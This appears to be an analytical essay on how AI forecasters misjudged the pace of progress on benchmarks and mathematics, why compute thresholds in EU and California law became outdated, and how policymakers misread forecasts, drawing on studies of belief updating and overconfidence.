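How well the defence holds up depends on what a threshold is for. If officials want early notice of what the leading companies are building, a compute threshold still works, because those companies have mostly used their efficiency gains to train larger models instead of cheaper ones. The first developer to reach a dangerous ability will probably be far above the threshold. A threshold is much worse at identifying developers who reach the same ability later. If efficiency triples each year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take about 2 × 10²⁵ after 18 months. That is below California's threshold but above Europe's, an advantage that people who call Europe's lower threshold outdated tend to overlook.

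Regulators would have to lower the computing threshold every year to keep catching models with a given level of ability, but they would have to raise it to keep the list of models short.

### What regulators changed

Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ so that it would cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argued that 10²⁵ caught older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that officials can examine only a limited number. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list with a numerical estimate of training compute, only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above 10²⁶. If Epoch AI's forecast of about 30 such models by the start of 2027 is right, the higher threshold would have gone from covering too few models to covering too many in less than two years.

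They therefore also proposed reviewing the threshold twice a year or setting it automatically, for example at one tenth of the largest known training run. In mid-2025 that would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵, and six models on the list would have exceeded it. One was Google's first Gemini Ultra, which was by then a year and a half old and well behind newer models that had used less compute. An automatic threshold would keep up with larger training runs, but it still wouldn't reliably track capability, and it would depend on companies disclosing their largest runs.

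*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to spare local firms. The French company Mistral had two models on Epoch AI's list, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10²⁵, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would have exempted both. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who often warns about AI's dangers, also supported revising the threshold, so not everyone who wanted a change wanted less regulation.

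The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without a new law. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had planned to brief member states in September 2025 but had still not committed to a change by the following April, when tens more models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act for the first time. It dealt with matters such as late standards and apps that create fake nude images, and left the threshold at 10²⁵.

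Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand access to models above the 10²⁵ threshold, fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover and have a model taken off the market. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission, describes private talks with developers as the office's preferred tool and says that most of the relevant companies have signed its code of practice. An outdated threshold does less harm if officials focus on the leading companies, but a smaller developer just above it still has to comply and cannot count on being left alone.

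When Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Leicht, in *Powerless Predictions*, blames the bill's supporters for ignoring forecasts that compute thresholds would become less and less precise, and thinks this contributed to the veto. It may have, but a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which had the same threshold of 10²⁶. The duties had changed most, and now consisted largely of publishing and reporting. The threshold's imprecision evidently mattered less to him when the law required less of the companies that crossed it.

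SB 53 counts the computing power used in later rounds of training as well as the first, which includes some of what reasoning models use, but it does not count the computing power used when a model answers. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to advise every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the definition of a frontier model needs updating. Only the legislature can then change the threshold. Meanwhile, the federal government has acted without a computing threshold. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, officials cited the model's capabilities rather than the computing power used to train it.

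## Why forecasters were wrong about pace and shape

Europe's compute threshold soon became outdated, partly because reasoning models arrived within a year of the deal that set it. These models also helped speed up progress on most benchmarks, and for about a year forecasters could not tell whether the speed-up would last. Many of their errors in 2025 came from that uncertainty. It cannot explain the earlier errors of 2022, or forecasts of faster progress than actually occurred.

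### Between two trends

In early 2025 Todd could extrapolate from either the slower rate of progress before 2024 or the faster rate since then. He did not know whether the faster rate would continue, so he often forecast about halfway between the two.

Cotra (2026) describes a similar compromise in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that the recent trend was faster and raised the median forecast to 24 hours. But if the horizon kept doubling every four months, roughly as it did between o1 and GPT-5, it would reach about 48 hours by the end of the year (5 × 2^(13/4), counting 13 months from the release of Opus 4.5). Cotra's median was much closer to the old trend than to the new one, and even the 80th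 percentile, 40 hours, was below the recent trend. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours.

Averaging two trends keeps the likely error small, but the average will be wrong if either trend continues. A forecaster who finds both plausible can still give a median between them, as long as the stated range extends well past both.

Progress also accelerated further. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score rose 2.9 points in the 16 weeks from o3 to GPT-5 and 8.6 points in the 30 weeks from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro. The weekly gain was over 50% larger in the second period, though each score is uncertain by about two points. Todd admits he gave too little weight to the possibility of further acceleration.

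The participants in the 2022 tournament cannot blame their errors on a change of trend, because they submitted their last forecasts about 18 months before the faster trend began. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 cannot blame it either. Their median date for solving a famous mathematics problem was 2054, but even the old trend gave little reason to expect a wait of thirty years.

### FrontierMath and the odds

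Todd's other explanation is that he misread benchmark scores. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Doubling is a reasonable rule for low scores, but it soon gives impossible ones. A better rule uses the odds of solving a problem, which are

odds = score / (1 − score)

If AI improves steadily, its score on a benchmark often follows an S-shaped curve. The score rises slowly while only the easiest problems are within reach, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest are left. On such a curve, the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor each year.

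The best score on FrontierMath was 2% when AI Digest opened its survey in December 2024, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. The odds, meaning the ratio of correct to incorrect answers, rose from 0.020 to 0.686, a factor of about 34. Another year of growth by the same factor would raise the odds to about 23, which is a score of 96%, while another gain of 38.7 percentage points would bring the score to 79%.

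However, OpenAI announced a score of 24% for o3 later that same December. Starting from that figure gives very different forecasts for the end of 2026:

| Score in December 2024 | Straight line | Constant growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 79% | 96% |
| 24%, after o3 | 57% | 60% |

By September 2026 the best score was 94%. The starting point mattered more than the method, though Todd is right that a straight line can mislead. Switching from a straight line to odds moves the forecast by 17 points in the first row and only 3 in the second, while changing the starting point moves it by 22 points with a straight line and 36 with odds. Even using odds, a forecast that started from o3's score would have reached only 60%. Fitting a curve to many scores would have made the forecast depend less on one announcement.

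Forecasters can also rely too heavily on the S-curve. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixing software faults, some AI Digest respondents forecast about 90%, arguing that scores rise fast once they reach the steep part of the curve. The result was 80.9%. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run had together solved only 87% of the problems, so the curve may have been levelling off well below 100%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, a few respondents forecast scores above 1.82, roughly the theoretical maximum.

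### Different problems, different scores

The FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. OpenAI ran its own test of o3 on 180 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, while Epoch AI's later tests used 290. OpenAI may also have given o3 better tools or more computing power than Epoch AI's tests allowed. In November 2025 Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text per problem, because they kept reaching the previous limit.

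The largest change came on 12 June 2026, when Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the ranking of models stayed similar but scores were "higher across the board". The 40.7% is from the old version and the 94% is from the corrected one, so the difference overstates how much AI improved.

*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI's change log for the main part of the benchmark, lists 123 corrected problems and 5 deleted ones, out of 300. If every error had caused Epoch AI to mark a right answer wrong, no model could have scored above about 57% on the old version. Some of the errors may have been harmless, but Epoch AI had earlier found that all its runs of all its models had together solved 57% of the problems, and guessed that repeated runs would not reach 70%. The expert panel's median forecast of 55% for the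 end of 2027 may therefore have been close to the highest score that the old problems allowed. The panellists did not know this, so they deserve no credit for it, but it makes their forecast look less wrong.

A fairer check uses a score from the old version. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 50%, as Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports. The table's two straight lines give 44% and 48% for that date, and the odds give 44% and 56%. So progress was faster than three of the four extrapolations but slower than the fastest. (OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has all the main problems, with solutions to most of them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Of the hardest problems, OpenAI has only some, and the model solved 25% of those and 55% of the rest.)

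In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected problems. The corrections explain part of the rise from 50%, but scores of 87% and 94% still mean that AI can solve nearly all of these problems, which few forecasters expected so soon.

### When "no change" works

Superforecasters built their reputations by forecasting elections, wars and prices, where most of the dramatic events people ask about do not happen by the deadline. Starting from the base rate and adjusting it cautiously works well on such questions.

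This habit can hide a serious weakness. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to each of 100 dramatic events, and five of them happen. Their average Brier score is about 0.05, which looks excellent. But if ten of the questions were about AI and all five events were among them, the score on those ten was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time. Something like this happened in the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters did about as well as experts overall but worse on AI. The expert panel's early forecasts for a Millennium problem were also close to the rate at which people had solved such problems in the past.

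AI enthusiasts made the opposite mistake about public opinion, expecting too much change. When AI Digest ran its survey, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. A forecast of no change would have been off by about 0.2 percentage points, but the median forecast was 1.4 points too high. A few respondents forecast more than 5%, partly because they expected job losses and safety fears to draw public attention. But respondents guessed 20 points too low on Cybench, the cybersecurity test. Epoch AI read their explanations and concluded that some had mainly cited the benchmark's difficulty and had not extrapolated the existing trend.

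Relying too much on base rates explains the superforecasters' errors better than it explains those of AI researchers, who see rapid technical change in their own work. Economists also relied on a base rate, the slow spread of earlier technologies, and their economic forecasts have mostly been right so far.

### Expecting AI to learn in the human order

AI learned mathematical skills in a different order from students, who learn to write a clear argument and cite other people's work long before they solve a research problem. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems whose solutions run to at most 12 pages. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine, but expert reviewers gave a third of its answers negative average scores for exposition. ProofCouncil uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven problems by itself but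 cited earlier work adequately in only four of its ten answers.

Forecasters who expected AI to acquire abilities in the same order as humans put original mathematics near the end. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 even expected machines to solve long-unsolved mathematical problems three years after they could do every task better than people. The forecaster Robert de Neufville made a related error in 2025, when he thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) drops this objection because AI has since solved important open problems in mathematics. By August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus forecasting competition.

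The same assumption can lead forecasters to expect progress too soon. If intelligence could be measured on a single scale, a machine that wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad should also handle ordinary office work easily. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would surpass any single person by the end of 2025 makes most sense under that assumption. AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed.

How hard a problem is for people still partly predicts how hard it is for AI. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of Paul Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. AI companies have solved far more famous problems, but often without disclosing how much they spent or how many attempts failed. In a lecture that year, the mathematician Terence Tao said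 of such results that "successes are announced and failures are not." Most open problems are therefore still much harder for AI than problems with known answers, as many panellists expected.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

In 2021, before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the next five years of AI, at a weekend workshop. Nardo (2026) went through its claims in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and found that it is one of the best forecasts in the field, but mainly on technical matters.

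Kokotajlo expected text-predicting programs to become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they work, then agents that work in groups. He predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and Meta's Llama 3.1, released that year, used 3.8 × 10²⁵. He also foresaw that chatbots would talk about their feelings and that companies would shape what the chatbots said.

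He did much worse on politics and culture. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, but it was smaller than he feared. He also expected the internet to split into ideological blocs, such as one for a Christian coalition, and it did not. He has since said he was "probably just wrong" that AI would shift people's political views. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote four years later, contains a similar mistake. In it, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026, but in December 2026 DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing.

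According to Nardo, good AI forecasters had an edge because they took the lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the projections sounded like science fiction. Forecasters can't draw such a line for how Democrats will come to see the dangers of AI, or for whether America and China will negotiate. Nardo argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI, so this edge will matter less.

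The political forecasts also failed because they depended on a chain of earlier events. AI propaganda can transform politics only if AI can write it well, campaigns use it widely and readers believe it. Better models guarantee only the first of these. Most of Kokotajlo's political forecasts were bold, and bold political forecasts usually fail, so someone who expected politics as usual would have been more accurate. The superforecasters had expected AI to change as slowly as politics usually does, and Kokotajlo to some extent made the opposite mistake about politics.

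Nardo cites as further evidence that *AI 2027* is less precise than the 2021 story, although a team spent months on it and looked only about two years ahead. This is less convincing, because much of the imprecision is about when AI will reach certain abilities, which is a technical question. The team may simply have been more careful about stating its uncertainty.

### Was everyone too slow?

Todd concludes that almost everyone except company leaders underestimated AI over the past 18 months. This is clearly true of benchmarks and mathematics, but less so of AI forecasts in general. *AI 2027* is a counterexample, since Lifland and Kokotajlo found that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the pace it predicted. The researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted dates that were too early about as often as too late.

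The choice of period matters because Todd's 18 months fall entirely within the faster trend. He also scored only five formal forecasts of his own. Three results fell within his stated ranges and two were far above them, but two misses would be on the same side half the time by chance.

The timing of the check creates another bias. A forecast can turn out to be too slow long before its deadline, but it can turn out to be too fast only once the deadline has passed. Suppose forecasters in 2022 predicted a hundred events for 2027, and half of the events come two years early and half two years late. Anyone who checks in 2026 will find fifty forecasts that were too slow and none that were too fast. Similarly, AI has already beaten the panel's FrontierMath forecast for 2030, while Todd's revenue forecast for the end of 2026, which may prove too high, is still open. The AI Forecast Ledger has roughly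 the opposite bias, because it collects the loudest predictions, many of which had early deadlines.

Forecasters also tend to answer questions about things likely to change quickly. Researchers usually build a benchmark when current models fail it but seem likely to improve, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Answers in mathematics and programming are also unusually easy to check, which makes it easier to train AI in those fields. The same forecasters might have seemed to underestimate progress much less if they had been asked about household robots.

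A test that models have mostly solved is a poor measure of how wrong a forecast was. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because few of METR's tasks are that long. The lower end would mean almost no progress since Opus 4.5, and the upper end would be far above Cotra's whole central range. Cotra did not take the figure literally, but still judged the January forecasts much too conservative.

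Hindsight also weakens the explanations, because forecasters who already know the result can easily find a mistake that accounts for it. If progress had returned to the slower trend in 2025, Todd's halfway forecasts would have looked prudent or even too fast. His best evidence for his explanation is that he changed his method by the end of 2025 and reports that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

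### From next year's benchmarks to AGI

None of this shows who is right about AGI. The only AGI forecasts that can be checked so far are those whose dates have passed, and they were all wrong, so there are no successes to learn from. Even after AGI arrives, one event will not show who is generally good at predicting such things.

Short-run results are weak evidence about long-run forecasting skill because people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. According to Epoch AI, an important difference between him and Eli Lifland is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. If both correctly forecast that AI will score 90% on a test, neither has a reason to move towards the other's view of AGI.

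*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander says researchers still need to learn how much of this success carries over to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasts of AGI differ even more from the questions on which people and AI systems have built their track records.

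### Which errors forecasters could have avoided

A fair judgement depends on what people could have known when they made their forecasts.

| Error | What they could have known | Avoidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Using a straight line for low benchmark scores | The best MATH score had jumped from 6.9% to 50.3% by June 2022 | Yes |
| Forecasting beyond a test's maximum | AI Digest's background notes gave the limits for RE-Bench | Yes |
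| Giving a range that left out the recent trend | METR had published the data on recent models | Yes |
| Expecting sudden political change | Such change is rare | Mostly |
| Putting famous mathematics problems decades away | Computers could already check proofs, which made training easier | Partly |
| Doubting that the faster trend would last | Only about a year of data existed in early 2025 | No |
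| Trusting the old FrontierMath problems | Epoch AI announced the full extent of the errors in June 2026 | No |

The mathematics forecasts are the hardest to judge. In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that AI would solve a Millennium problem within two years. But several routes to an early solution were already visible, and some panellists described them in 2025. Forecasters could have given the early years a higher probability than the historical rate implied without expecting any particular route to succeed.

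## Why policymakers misread the forecasts

Better forecasts would have prevented only some of the mistakes that governments made about AI. In August 2025, METR's measurements showed progress continuing at its usual rate, but according to Dean Ball, some officials in Washington expected a plateau that summer. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on how officials and the public handle evidence, and the results suggest several reasons for such mistakes. The experiments dealt with subjects such as school meals, defence spending and epidemics rather than forecasts about AI, so applying the results to AI takes some guesswork.

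### One launch and the trend

Most officials learn about AI progress from new products. Sam Altman told Congress in May 2023 that one reason for releasing GPT-4 was that people and institutions "need time to update and adjust". According to Transformer, this approach mostly worked until GPT-5. But a launch is a noisy measure of progress, because the company decides when it happens, how big the model is and what to call it.

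There is a standard rule for how far one piece of evidence should move a belief:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (evidence − old estimate)

k = (old uncertainty)² / [(old uncertainty)² + (uncertainty of the evidence)²]

Suppose an official expects AI to gain 10 points a year on some index, give or take 3, and a disappointing launch suggests 2 points, give or take 6. Then k is 9/(9 + 36), or 0.2, and the estimate should fall to 8.4. An official who overlooks how noisy the launch is, and treats it as no less certain than the earlier estimate, will use a k of 0.5 and drop to 6. (All these numbers are invented.)

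Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested whether people make this error. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an aid programme on school enrolment, saw two hypothetical study results, and then assigned probabilities again. The results were randomly better or worse than the person had expected, and came with wide margins of error, narrow ones or none.

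Participants revised their estimates more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to the margins of error, although the second finding was often not statistically significant. Vivalt and Coville simulated how these habits would affect someone who read six studies. The person would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, only slightly more than the 4.1 a careful reader would expect. But they would be much too sure of that estimate, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2.

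Policymakers were not measurably more biased than researchers. They did start out more certain, despite knowing less about the programmes, and they expected larger effects. (On average their expectations were close to what real studies of cash transfers had found, so optimism was not the problem.)

GPT-5 was good news for David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, who wanted light regulation. He wrote that the world might be in a "best case scenario for AI". His reaction fits the pattern in the experiment, though it is only one example.

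A year earlier, Leicht (2024) had warned in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that officials might take a plateau as proof that past warnings were false. He thought this would be dangerous because chips would keep getting cheaper and more people would adopt AI during the plateau, so the next advance could spread faster than the last. There was no plateau, but a launch looked like one, and officials who relaxed did not get the extra time a real plateau would have given them.

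### Medians heard as promises

A well-calibrated forecaster expects half of all events to happen after their median dates, so an official who treats those dates as promises will think the forecaster wrong half the time. Treating the most likely year as a promise is a worse mistake, since that year may have only a 20% chance. Newspapers treated forecasts in roughly this way in January 2026, when they reported later dates for the *AI 2027* forecast as the delay of a prophecy. Someone who never gives a date can look more reliable because they have nothing to revise.

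Officials may be especially prone to hear "probably" as "certainly". In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty countries. They were nearly all the students in the classes he surveyed at four defence colleges. Each official judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts. A random subset of the officials answered in words instead of numbers.

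| What officials said of a statement | How often it was true |
|---|---|
| 90% likely | 57% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| 10% likely | 32% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. They were more overconfident about forecasts than about facts, though the forecasting questions may have been harder.

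Friedman also found that officials tended to overestimate the chance of whichever claim they were asked about. He gave some officials a question and others the reverse. For example, half might estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and half the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but over 280 such pairs they added up to 110%.

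Considering only one outcome at a time could help explain why officials have misjudged AI in both directions. A minister briefed on the question "Is AI hitting a wall?" may too readily believe that it is, and one briefed on "Is AGI imminent?" may make the same mistake. Friedman recommends considering several outcomes at once. In 2002 American analysts asked whether Iraq's aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium. They might have done better to ask whether the tubes were for centrifuges or for rockets, their actual use. The equivalent for AGI would be to ask how likely it is to arrive by 2028, between 2029 and 2035, and later or never.

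Two minutes of reading about earlier officials' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274 (lower is better). That is a large gain for so little reading, but still worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to every question. The surveys measured quick intuitions, and a set of hard questions makes anyone look overconfident. Friedman also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who turned out to be too cautious. A government's considered judgement may therefore be much better than its officials' first guesses, though a post on X two days after a product launch is probably closer to a first guess.

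### Growth that doubles

Suppose someone tells an official that the longest task AI can reliably complete takes a person 1.5 hours, and that this length doubles every four months. At that rate, it will reach 96 hours in two years. If the official instead adds 1.5 hours every four months, they will expect 10.5 hours.

People often underestimate exponential growth. *Intuition and exponential growth* illustrates this with an old legend in which the inventor of chess asks a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, and double the previous number on each square after that. The request sounds modest, but the 64 squares would take about 18 quintillion grains. Econlib (2009), an economics blog, quotes a study in which about 90% of participants underestimated the effect of compound economic growth, though experts did so somewhat less than others.

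Knowing that people underestimate exponential growth doesn't help much either. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of those asked to predict case numbers thought other people would guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, linked the error to public support for policy. In March 2020 they asked Americans to estimate the number of Covid cases on each of the previous five days. Participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%, guessing too high for the early days and too low for the last two. In a second experiment, three sentences explaining that cases doubled every three days reduced the error and made people more willing to support social distancing. In a third, everyone was told the doubling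 time, but some had to estimate cases in three-day steps. Their estimates for day 15 were 173% higher than those of people who estimated day 15 directly.

These participants were members of the public. *Is my visualization better than yours?* reports, citing other work, that government officials also misjudged the growth of Covid, but none of these studies showed officials a chart of AI progress.

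How growth is presented seems to matter a good deal. Doubling times mislead people less than percentage growth rates do, and the 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* came close to the right answer when the chart had a logarithmic scale. Anyone briefing a minister on time horizons could use both doubling times and a logarithmic scale, but neither can show whether the doubling will continue. People who underestimate exponential growth still expect growth, so this bias might explain why an official expected slow progress, but it is a poor explanation for why one thought progress had stopped.

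### Finding an agreeable expert

AI experts disagree so widely that an official can find one to support almost any policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, disagreed widely about the Millennium problems.

There is good evidence that officials' politics affect how they interpret facts. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Behavioural Government* describes an experiment in which Danish politicians were asked whether a public or a private school was performing better. They were much less likely to answer correctly when the right answer conflicted with their ideology. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri found the same tendency in *Biased Policy Professionals* among staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid ministry, whose job is to be impartial.

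In its first week, the Trump administration seems to have believed AI companies about how valuable AI would be, but not about how dangerous. On his first day back in office, the president revoked the Biden order on testing powerful models. The next day he announced Stargate, a huge data centre project, beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. This selective belief can reasonably be defended, since the companies were staking large sums on AI's value but could issue warnings without risking any. Still, Sacks went on opposing limits on releases even after he had taken Mythos seriously, so the administration probably settled on its policy before it judged the forecasts.

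Officials do sometimes change their minds. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020), a study with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, found that mayors would pay their own money to learn the results of policy evaluations and updated their beliefs after learning them. A mayor choosing how to collect taxes may have less to defend, though, than a president with a national AI strategy.

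### Warnings from people with something to sell

AI companies have given officials reasons to distrust them. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes how OpenAI's Sam Altman won praise from both parties in Congress for his candour about future dangers. But he brushed off questions about privacy and copyright, which affected products he was already selling, and proposed a licensing scheme that was "not for what these models are capable of today". The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

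It makes sense to discount such warnings, but by how much? Suppose an official gives a new model a 20% chance of being dangerous. A company that gains from alarm might warn about 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones. Its warning should then raise the official's estimate to only 28%. Now suppose that outside testers, who would flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, report a danger as well. The estimate should jump to 78%. (These figures are invented too.)

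On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, an official had some reason to dismiss the announcement as marketing. That reason was much weaker once Britain's AI Security Institute and Mozilla had tried the model and provided outside evidence.

### Slow laws and other people's tests

A legislator can read a forecast correctly and still pass a law that is out of date when it takes effect. European negotiators agreed on their compute threshold in December 2023, and the Commission could first fine a developer under it in August 2026. At the 4.6-fold annual growth Epoch AI measured, the largest training runs would have grown almost sixtyfold between those dates. A law that was easier to adjust would have helped the negotiators more than a better forecast of 2026.

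The lack of testing inside government is a more direct cause of misjudgement. O'Shaughnessy thinks leaders are much less able to evaluate claims about AI than, say, predictions about whether China will invade Taiwan, and that the media and investors reward hype. Officials who can't test a model themselves have to rely on how its launch went or on whoever contacts them. In June 2026, for instance, the findings that prompted the action against Anthropic's Fable 5 came from Amazon, not from the Commerce Department's testing centre.

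### Leicht's missing strategists

In *Powerless Predictions*, written in spring 2025, Leicht puts some of the blame on the people closest to the forecasters. Plenty of them predict AI progress and plenty lobby for laws, he argues, but almost nobody works out what the predictions imply for political strategy. Some policy professionals reply that this work goes on in private. Leicht doubts it, because the campaigns of 2023 and 2024 showed no sign of it. Besides the trouble with compute thresholds, he lists three things that advocates of AI safety failed to foresee:

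- As AI became more useful to business, governments would have more reason to promote it. He blames this for the failure of the international safety summits "at the hands of France".
- Close ties to one political party would make AI safety a partisan issue. President Trump then repealed President Biden's order, and the American safety institute was in danger.
- Companies had reasons of their own to make their models reasonably hard to misuse. Advocates exaggerated the near-term harm and lost credibility.

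He thinks timing matters more in AI than in most fields. A proposal can go out of date before it is finished. Politicians have few fixed positions on AI, so a single event can change their views considerably. But economic and military interests normally outweigh the advocates, which leaves only short periods when a new law is possible.

The release of Mythos later opened such a period, and the president signed an order within two months. Work on one of the testing plans had reportedly begun before the release, which fits Leicht's view that the proposals people have ready are the ones that get used.

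But his examples support a slightly different conclusion from the one he draws. Two of the three above are failures to predict politics, which AI forecasters have been bad at, and a better timeline for AGI would not have helped anyone predict what France would do.

Leicht recommends that each organisation bet on one specific future. For instance, a group that expects job losses to come first should ally with unions, write policies for displaced workers, and accept that it may become irrelevant if it is wrong. A group that bet in 2025 on mass unemployment would still be waiting for it, while one that bet on hacking would have had its chance to act in April 2026. This approach may suit a dozen advocacy groups with different bets, but a government has to deal with whatever happens.

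### The charge that officials believed too much

Other critics think that policymakers have been too credulous. In September 2023, O'Shaughnessy feared that governments would neglect existing problems such as privacy and discrimination. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was then talking about "superintelligent" AI and planning a summit on AI safety. O'Shaughnessy noted that the voluntary commitments the White House had negotiated with AI companies covered only models more powerful than any that existed. He also worried that belief in superintelligence would justify costly measures, such as licences for training a model or harsher restrictions on China, and would move decisions into security forums that shut out civil rights groups.

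His doubts about the technology have held up poorly. He suggested that progress might stall without new breakthroughs, and that scientists deserved the credit for discoveries attributed to AI. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, at least one by finding a counterexample. His point about neglected problems doesn't depend on those doubts, because a biased hiring program does the same harm whether or not superintelligence is coming.

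But most of the measures that governments took in 2023 imposed little burden. The American order required companies to report and test, and it lasted fifteen months. Britain set up its testing institute around the time of Sunak's summit. Even if Sunak was too worried about superintelligence, the institute proved useful, because in 2026 it produced some of the best independent evidence about Mythos.

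*Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, March 2025) makes a similar charge: "When policymakers buy the hype, the public pays for it." It cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That finding doesn't establish the title's claim about timing, because a researcher could doubt that larger models alone would be enough and still expect AGI within five years by some other route. The AI Impacts surveys would have supported the title better, with a median forecast of 2047 for machines that can do every task.

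Salvaggio is more convincing on definitions. He describes a conversation in which Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, and the journalist Ezra Klein went through several meanings of AGI, ending with systems that replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio says that description would fit a calculator. Dario Amodei of Anthropic means something smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft means a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. A minister who hears that AGI will arrive by 2028 needs to ask which definition the forecaster is using.

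He also warns against putting off hard decisions in the hope that AGI will make them easier, as when people defend AI's energy use by saying AI will solve climate change. Officials can make this mistake even if the forecasts are right, because emissions continue in the meantime.

### Whether a risk probability can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept forecasts of benchmarks and economic effects, but not probabilities of human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. The first is to count similar past cases, as an insurer does with drivers' accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction and nothing else is similar enough. The second is to calculate it from a theory, as an astronomer can work out the risk of a large asteroid from the physics and from thousands of small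 impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

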